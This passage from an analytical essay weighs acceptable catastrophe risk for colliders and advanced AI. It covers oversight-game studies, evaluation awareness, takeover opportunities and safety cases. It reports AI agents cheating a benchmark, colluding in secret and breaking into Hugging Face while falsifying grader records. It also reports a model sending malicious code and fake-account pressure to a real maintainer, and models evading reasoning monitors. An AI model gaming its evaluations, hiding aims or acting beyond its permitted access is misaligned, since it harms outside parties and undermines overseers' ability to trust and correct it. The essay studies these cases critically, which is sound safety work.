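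Kent compared the limits with British rules for radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk to the few people most exposed below one in a million. Treating everyone on Earth with the same care would mean a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations, which he conceded was controversial, would make it ten million times stricter. Officials at both laboratories had discussed a much looser test, which accepted any risk smaller than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many others die naturally.

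The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit based on one piece of evidence, not a forecast. Kent's criticism therefore refutes the claim that cosmic rays alone were reassuring enough, but it doesn't weaken the theoretical arguments. It is hard to dispute his main recommendation that people should agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and that the debate should include experts with no stake in the experiment.

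### How small a chance is small enough

A simple rule makes the argument from stakes precise. Suppose a project brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it ends in disaster, both compared with never attempting it. If the chance of disaster is p, the average result is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive only if

p < B/(B + L).

If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the project is worth attempting only if p is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The rule assumes that people care about average results. Those who are especially averse to catastrophe would set the limit lower.

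It also assumes that the choice is now or never, which is seldom true. Suppose people could wait, and further research would reveal any danger, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a share c. Waiting has an expected value of (1 − p)(1 − c)B, because people go ahead if the project is safe and give it up if it isn't. Going ahead at once is better only if p < cB/(cB + L). If the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, the limit falls to about 0.01 per cent, ten times stricter than before. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974 that when one choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more, keeping the other choice open has value in itself.

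If research would reveal only a fraction q of dangers, L in the last formula becomes qL, and the limit rises. A more harmful delay also raises the limit, but never above the now-or-never limit. If the same loss could happen without the project, with probability r, and the project would remove that danger, the now-or-never limit becomes (B + rL)/(B + L). The table gives the results when the loss is 1,000 times the benefit.

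| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Now or never | 0.1% |
| Waiting reveals any danger and costs a tenth of the benefit | 0.01% |
| Waiting reveals any danger and costs half the benefit | 0.05% |
| Waiting reveals a tenth of dangers and costs a tenth of the benefit | 0.1% |
| Now or never, but the project removes a 1% risk of the same loss | 1.1% |

People who disagree about AI would use different numbers. Someone who expects it to make the whole future twice as good would set B equal to L, and in a now-or-never choice could accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. But if waiting would reveal any danger and lose a thousandth of the benefit, that person's limit would drop to 0.1 per cent. Much of the case for caution therefore depends on whether a delay would produce useful research, rather than on the size of the stakes.

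### When the safety argument might be wrong

Applying such a limit requires an estimate of p, and experts can be wrong about p for reasons their calculations leave out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. Then

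P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term is then almost exactly one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

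Flaws at that rate are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they checked all of them as closely as the top journals do. The strangelet calculation based on exploding stars had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3 per cent chance of error somewhere. Los Alamos, the laboratory that had correctly concluded that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, also made a serious mistake. Its weapons designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. Fallout reached some of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

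Very small probability estimates deserve suspicion because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. Physicists did not publish odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that he and his colleagues had made a mistake was far greater than that.

Ord and colleagues then considered what approving the LHC would require if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without further argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

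Their formula is correct, but they admit that its last number is very hard to estimate. One in a thousand looks much too high for colliders. Jaffe and colleagues had pointed out that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray evidence, even if real, would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. A physicist who found a mistake in the Moon argument would still have no reason to think that strangelets exist. When a safety argument fails, people still have whatever else they know, and they knew a great deal that was relevant to colliders.

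Developers of advanced AI have less to rely on if their main safety argument fails. Suppose a company argues that a system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The total risk is then about 0.1 per cent, which would use up the whole now-or-never allowance in the table. Refining the one-in-a-million estimate would barely reduce that total. The company would need a second argument that didn't depend on the first, as Giddings and Mangano had.

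### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark and his colleagues want companies to estimate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. They call this probability the Compton constant, an awkward name given how little is known about Compton's own figure. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also describes a way to measure how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

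Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, each with a "Guard" that tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue and tries to pick the correct answer. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. They then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability.

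They used these lines to estimate how a chain of supervision would perform. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success for a final system 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability was 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The Debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

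These poor odds come from games in which the researchers told the models to play the villain, so they don't show how often a model would choose to. The researchers also assumed that the fitted lines continue beyond the models they tested and that each link in the chain is independent. The escape in Wargames was a story that another language model judged. Engels and colleagues say that estimating the risk of losing control would require more realistic tests. Tegmark was less reserved in public. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is close to the failure rate in the two hardest games, but results from those games are not good evidence about the fate of humanity.

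They argue, more usefully, that a small risk adds up if people keep taking it. If each new system brings a 10 per cent chance of losing control for good, and companies build one a year, the chance of still being in control falls to 50 per cent after about six and a half years. If each system brings a 0.1 per cent chance, that takes almost 700 years. A limit that looks safe for one release may therefore be too loose for an industry that makes many.

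### Objections to the argument from stakes

The most common complaint is that large enough stakes could justify forbidding anything. Philosophers call an extreme version Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to be reason enough to obey. Ord and colleagues consider whether their method would prohibit dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. The argument from stakes therefore applies only when there is a plausible mechanism for the harm. The strangelet scenario barely met this requirement, because theorists doubted every step of it.

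*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that Pascal's mugging concerns tiny probabilities, and the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are much larger. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of disaster at 10 to 20 per cent, while LeCun thinks it negligible. If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, the now-or-never limit is 0.1 per cent. Even Belrose and Pope's estimate of 1 per cent is ten times that limit, so they would need to argue that the benefits are larger relative to the loss or that doing without AI is itself dangerous.

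The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that if precaution means avoiding any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. People think precaution tells them what to do only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. This decisively answers anyone who assumes that delay does no harm. It doesn't refute the threshold rule, which counts the harm from delay and the dangers of inaction, and Sunstein himself supported special precautions against catastrophes. But it does mean that supporters of a strict standard for AI must estimate what people would lose by waiting.

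Critics can also say that the physicists had a well-tested theory, whereas people who assign probabilities to an AI catastrophe are guessing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares these people to the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and officials often have to act on experts' rough judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. This argument supports using uncertain numbers but doesn't make them more reliable. A 10 per cent estimate from an AI researcher is a different kind of evidence from a physicist's account of why nitrogen won't burn, and much less informative.

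The lack of a theory weakens confident claims of safety as much as confident claims of doom. Bethe could explain why the air would not ignite, and Giddings and Mangano could explain what would save the Earth if their first argument failed. Brookhaven and CERN had to give such reasons before they ran their colliders, so the demand for a positive argument when everyone's life may be at stake is not unique to AI. Neither laboratory had to prove its case beyond all doubt. They also did not have to consider whether cosmic rays behave differently when studied, as an AI system might.

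## AI systems that can tell they are being tested

The third reason for holding AI to a higher bar is that an AI system may behave well only because somebody is testing it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. A system with aims its developers did not intend could use this ability to pass every test, then act on those aims later.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) compares AI with cars. Carmakers run crash tests, and drivers try new cars on quiet roads, so most faults appear when little is at stake. A fault that gets through usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wishes AI safety research worked like this and gives four reasons why it may not.

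Karnofsky names one problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while officials caught many of his rivals using drugs. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used them throughout his career. Similarly, if developers catch a model deceiving people, change its training, and then catch it less often, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at lying or at working out when it would be caught. Karnofsky thinks a model that is honest only when it might be caught could still be useful, if companies audited it in enough real situations.

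He names another problem after King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and learns what they think of him only after they have it. A model may likewise behave well while people can modify it or shut it down, so its behaviour then is poor evidence of what it would do if they no longer could.

The other two problems Karnofsky raised concern how capable AI systems are. In 2022, models were too weak to deceive their supervisors in the ways that worried him, so he compared studying them to studying human medicine in mice. That problem has largely gone away, because by 2026 researchers had many examples of deception to study. He also feared that methods that worked on roughly human-level systems would fail on far more capable ones, and nobody has been able to check that yet.

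### A real chance to seize power

Joe Carlsmith has stated the King Lear problem more exactly. If people need a model's good motives to prevent a takeover, they are assuming that the model will at some point have a real chance to take over. The decisive test would be to give it that chance and see whether it refuses. Nobody can run this test safely, because people may never regain control if the model fails. Developers therefore have to predict what it would do from its behaviour in situations where people could recover from a failure. Carlsmith thinks nobody yet knows how reliable such predictions are.

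Developers could stage fake opportunities instead, as long as the model couldn't tell them from real ones. Carlsmith points out that telling them apart is a skill that testers can measure safely, but they may find that the model has it. Building a convincing false world is often harder than spotting a mistake in one. For example, a model could wait until it saw evidence of technical progress that its testers could not have faked, although by then they might also have better ways to control it.

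Carlsmith also considers a model that misbehaves only rarely. If the model acts on one in 1,000 apparent opportunities to misbehave, and testers can stage only 100 convincing fake ones, they have less than a 10 per cent chance of catching it. If it later meets 10,000 real opportunities, it will act on about ten of them. Even when a fake opportunity exposes bad behaviour, training the model not to repeat it may teach it to recognise fakes rather than improve its motives.

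Carlsmith admits that most of this is true of people too. He finds little comfort in the comparison, because societies have rarely given anyone the chance to take absolute power, and the dictators who got it have a mixed record at best.

### How much a pass is worth

A short calculation shows how much evaluation awareness can matter. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is hiding bad aims. They have a test that 99 per cent of models without hidden bad aims pass, but only 10 per cent of models with them do. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be hiding bad aims and 900 would not. Ten of the 100 would pass, along with 891 of the 900. If the model passes, the chance that it is hiding bad aims is therefore 10 in 901, or about 1 per cent.

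Now suppose that concealing models usually recognise the test, and 90 per cent of them pass. Ninety would then pass along with the same 891, so the chance that a passing model is a concealing one is 90 in 981, or about 9 per cent. The developers would learn almost nothing from a pass.

In general, if p is the initial probability that the model is concealing bad aims, c is the chance that a concealing model passes and h is the chance that a well-behaved one does, the probability after a pass is

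pc / (pc + (1 − p)h).

The table keeps p at 10 per cent and h at 99 per cent.

| Chance that a concealing model passes | Probability of bad aims after a pass | Probability of bad aims after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 55% | 5.8% | 83% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 100% | 10.1% | 0% |

If every model that conceals its motives passes the test, a pass counts very slightly against a model, because the only models that fail are well-behaved ones that make mistakes. If some concealing models fail, a failure is still informative, even when so many pass that a pass is no longer reassuring. A regulator could reasonably block a release over a failed test without treating a pass as grounds for approval.

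Running more tests helps only if a model hiding bad aims might recognise one test and miss the next. If such a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten tests, ten passes would bring the probability of bad aims down to about 4 per cent. But a model that recognises one staged scenario will probably recognise others built in the same way, so further passes add almost no evidence. The rule of three fails for the same reason.

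The calculation does not show that any model is hiding anything. The 10 per cent starting probability of concealment was an assumption, and someone who started at 0.1 per cent would still be at about 0.1 per cent after a model passed a test that most concealing models recognise. Well-behaved models may recognise tests too, so recognition alone is not evidence of concealment. Evaluation awareness removes a reason for confidence, but people who want a higher bar must still justify their starting figure.

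AI models have passed many published tests, but it is uncertain how much those results show. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed case. This is less reassuring if a model inclined to sabotage would have guessed what the test was for.

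### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account of why they did it is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent testing group formerly called ARC Evals. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning agents wrote out before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

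OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents, each isolated from the others, working on a benchmark of hacking tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require, which they did not intend. About 1,200 agents, many with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and began working together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of these were copies of a research model that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had never intended to release.

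METR had another AI model sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored their work, in the hope of fooling the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions to the tasks or records of other agents' attempts. Agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called it malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

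Some agents also ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the other agents. That is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. An OpenAI researcher suggested this behavior might come from training agents to collaborate, but the investigators had no mandate to find out.

The agents in this incident knew they were in a test and cheated because of it, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument from deception, in which a model that knows it is in a test behaves well. They wrongly believed that a grader would read the record of their actions, so many looked for ways to falsify it. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them apparently small trials. The agents were trying to fool software and showed little interest in fooling people. The worst kind of exception that Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation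 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

These findings about motives are less certain than the numbers suggest. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed a list of seven questions in advance. The list left out whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. Because the transcripts were so long, they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators caught Sol describing malicious acts too charitably and could not rule out that it had misled them in other ways.

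The investigators had material that few others have had for working out an AI system's motives after an incident, yet they produced only a rough classification and did not have time to check it in detail. If motives are this hard to establish afterwards, even with the system's own reasoning available, a developer has little chance of verifying them before release. Critics can reasonably conclude that requiring proof of motives is unrealistic, while defenders of the requirement can conclude from the same evidence that companies are deploying systems they don't understand.

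### The maintainer whom Mythos 5 called a persona

AISI discovered an incident in its own testing the same month. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

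Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it did think they were characters, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack in a simulation.

Models on long tasks write summaries of their work so far and continue from them. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, while a separate program generated realistic results for its actions. In other runs, they stopped to ask it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

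After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even after 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said the attack would do harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

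This makes it harder to establish a model's motives by interviewing it. Examiners use polygraphs to catch false answers, but Mythos 5 gave the right answers and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm.

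Evaluation awareness can make a model behave better or worse. A model that suspects somebody is checking its conduct may avoid misbehaving, but one that thinks the people it would harm are imaginary may do things it would otherwise avoid. The second effect is dangerous in ordinary use, because a model may mistake a real situation for a test.

The obvious weakness of the replays is that they were simulations. A model that suspected this was right, and its attacks could not harm anyone. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing around it is real. This advice is sensible because in July Mythos 5 had said that real people were not real.

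### Why newer models behave better

Newer models have done better in some of these tests, but researchers have trouble establishing why. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it reasoned more often that somebody might be testing its alignment, and models that reasoned this way generally did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

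The disagreement matters because the test scores would look the same under either explanation, but developers should respond in opposite ways. If better training is responsible, the initial probability of bad aims has fallen and developers should carry on. If awareness of being tested is responsible, that probability is unchanged and the test has become less useful, as in the lower rows of the table.

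OpenAI's recent models raise the same difficulty. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before its release, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In November OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In its system card, a document about how it had tested the model, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, but they make the better workplace results harder to interpret.

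### Training that spoils the evidence

If testers can't rely on what a model does in a test, they can read the reasoning it writes before acting, as METR did at OpenAI. Developers can damage this evidence without meaning to. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who had judged the model by its reasoning alone would have reported a large improvement. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise its models' written reasoning.

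Training can also make a test misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways to improve the behavior of older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in one of their tests raised the models' scores on that test but not in separate audits. Someone who saw only the test scores would have thought that the models' motives had improved.

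Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that looked less like the test. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on stories about AI systems behaving well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. These results should encourage critics of a high bar, because they suggest developers can sometimes teach a model something more general than how to pass the test. But the evidence for this still comes from other tests. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, said alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

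### Whether the incidents justify a higher bar

Defenders of a high bar argue that models recognise more tests as they improve, so a clean result is weaker evidence about the systems that could do the most damage. Developers would then need evidence that does not depend on fooling the model, such as an understanding of its inner workings. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

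Critics can reply that people found the misconduct, investigated it and partly corrected it, as they do with aircraft and medicines. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. The institute published an account a week later and has since tightened its security and monitoring. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and let outsiders examine the transcripts. Even the motives look mundane, since most of the agents seem to have wanted to know how their work was being marked. The misconduct took place during a hacking test with some safeguards off, and many of the agents had impossible tasks.

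This description is fair about what happened after the incidents came to light, but it overstates how well they were detected. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026), and Hugging Face itself shut them out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January, which the company found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, a much stronger result than the first search could give.

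The investigations also fall short of those in aviation, where a government agency investigates crashes and the manufacturer can't choose which days it may examine. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training produced them, ideally with independent researchers. This demands much less than verifying motives before release, and critics who compare AI with other technologies have little reason to oppose it.

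The investigators found no sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake, which is somewhat reassuring. But hundreds of them broke into another company for a test score, and a harmless aim offers little protection if a system will do almost anything to achieve it. People know the agents' motive only because the agents wrote down their reasoning and made little effort to disguise it. Google's training run shows how easily that source of evidence could disappear.

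Critics' stronger reply is to rely less on motives. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and developers could apply the same rule to deployed models. But the case for safety would then depend on confinement, which can fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate attacked Hugging Face.

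## Safety cases and published risk reports

A developer that can't verify a model's motives may still have good reasons to think the model is safe to use. The third of the four demands, an affirmative case, asks the developer to set out those reasons for others to challenge. Engineers were refining one form of it, the safety case, long before frontier models existed. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Offshore oil and gas operators have had to produce them since 1992, four years after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator explains in its own terms why the plant is safe, and the regulator looks for gaps in the explanation.

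A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a reactor will shut down safely in an earthquake. Engineers break it into smaller claims: sensors will detect the shaking, the control rods will drop, and the core will stay cool. They keep dividing these until a test or a calculation can support each one. They must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the original one, so that a critic can point to the exact step that looks weak.

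Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, a few years after engineers wrote a safety case for that type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. He thought a competent safety case would have uncovered the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents "risk cases" instead.

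### Four arguments for a model's safety

Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the method to frontier AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They asked how a developer could argue that a system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and described four kinds of argument:

1. Inability: the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe.
2. Control: the system might be strong enough, but monitoring and restrictions would stop it.
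3. Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe, but it won't, because it behaves as its developers intend.
4. Deference: credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe.

Only the trustworthiness argument directly requires a finding about the system's motives. A company whose model checks payroll sums on an isolated computer can rely on the first two arguments. Deference raises the same question indirectly, because the company needs some reason to trust its advisers, which are also AI systems. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on later arguments in the list as models became more capable. If they are right, a law mandating safety cases would require little evidence about motives at first and a great deal later, even if its wording stayed the same.

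Akash Wasil left the standard of proof open in his 2023 post. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), he, Clymer and others proposed that regulators set a limit for each serious risk and that developers show their activities stay below it. Developers could use evidence about what a model does, how it works inside and how they trained it, as well as evidence about their own security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. This standard is much clearer than "beyond a reasonable doubt", although regulators would still have to choose the limits.

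In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Mikita Balesni and colleagues took up the hardest case, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A developer could argue that the model can't scheme, that it can't do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would hold even if it tried. They treated evidence that the model was well aligned only as extra support, and acknowledged that nobody had yet confidently met many of the conditions these arguments needed. It has since become difficult to argue that a model can't scheme, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated in secret and falsified records.

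### Evidence from inside the model

A trustworthiness argument needs evidence that a model can't easily fake, and many researchers hope to get it from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, warned in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) against expecting too much from it. Current methods make errors and leave part of what a network does unexplained. Researchers usually have no known correct answers to check their interpretations against, and they may find no sign of deception even when it is there. Nanda still thought the work was worth doing. A model may fool a test of its behaviour without fooling an examination of its internals, so developers are safer using both.

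The formula for evaluation awareness shows how much such evidence might help. Suppose a model has passed its behavioural tests and the chance that it is concealing bad aims is still 9 per cent. Researchers then examine its internals with a method that misses half of all concealing models and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of good ones. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. That is progress, but to reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent, the method would have to miss fewer than 1 per cent of concealing models. The miss rate is also uncertain, because researchers can measure it only on models with planted aims.

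Nanda's argument is a reason to doubt that researchers will soon be able to use interpretability to verify an AI system's motives. It isn't a reason to reject safety cases, since engineers often combine several imperfect kinds of evidence.

### Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of an affirmative case. Its policy at the time committed it to producing one for any future model that passed a capability threshold. The company would have to identify the most immediate risks "from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it had reduced them "to acceptable levels". No model had reached the threshold, and Anthropic knew of no other developer that had published a complete case of this kind.

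In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". They were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. They didn't think these two points were enough, so they also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

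The case therefore combined a modest claim about motives with claims about weakness and safeguards. Moderate confidence falls well short of verified motives, but the case didn't depend on motives alone. The document came out five months after Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic had two groups review the report, one of its own teams and METR. It removed some text from the public version that could help people misuse AI or was commercially sensitive. According to Anthropic (2025), METR saw all of the removed text and could comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Both groups agreed with the report's risk level but questioned some of its reasoning and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely accepted these criticisms, and say the exercise led Anthropic to change how it trains models so that their written reasoning is more faithful and easier to monitor.

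Anthropic called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because the company was describing the current risk, not arguing that it was below a limit set in advance. That is more candid, but a reader can accept the whole report and still not know whether Anthropic should have released the model.

### The February 2026 report

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Under version 3, which it was following by February 2026, it expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research "very low".

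Four claims supported the sabotage rating. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its training methods gave it little reason to expect dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6. Its tests had found none. The model wasn't capable of undermining those tests, and it was limited both in long software tasks and in how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down. The test results count as evidence because of the last two claims, which are about the model's limited abilities.

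Anthropic also said it would change its mind if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, as senior staff do. It would then consider serious harm from sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. People may still review that code carefully, but the company was relying less on keeping its models away from important work.

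Anthropic also changed the form of its conclusion. Its 2025 policy referred to acceptable levels of risk. In February it rated each risk, then argued that continuing to build and deploy AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because doing so kept the company in a position to do useful things. Counting benefits is reasonable, and the threshold rule for risky experiments does it too. But Anthropic was judging its own benefits, including the value of remaining a leading AI company, whereas a drug company may not approve its own drug on the ground that the world is better off if the company thrives.

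Anthropic assessed both how much its models add to the danger from other companies' models and how large the danger would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The second assessment is the better guide for a regulator, because under the first, each company could excuse itself by saying it adds only a little.

METR reviewed the section on automated research, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small, objected to the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field.

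A safety case is supposed to make this sort of scrutiny possible. Outsiders were able to find faults in Anthropic's argument because the company had written it down. But people had been using the model for about three months by the time METR published its review in May.

### The August 2026 report

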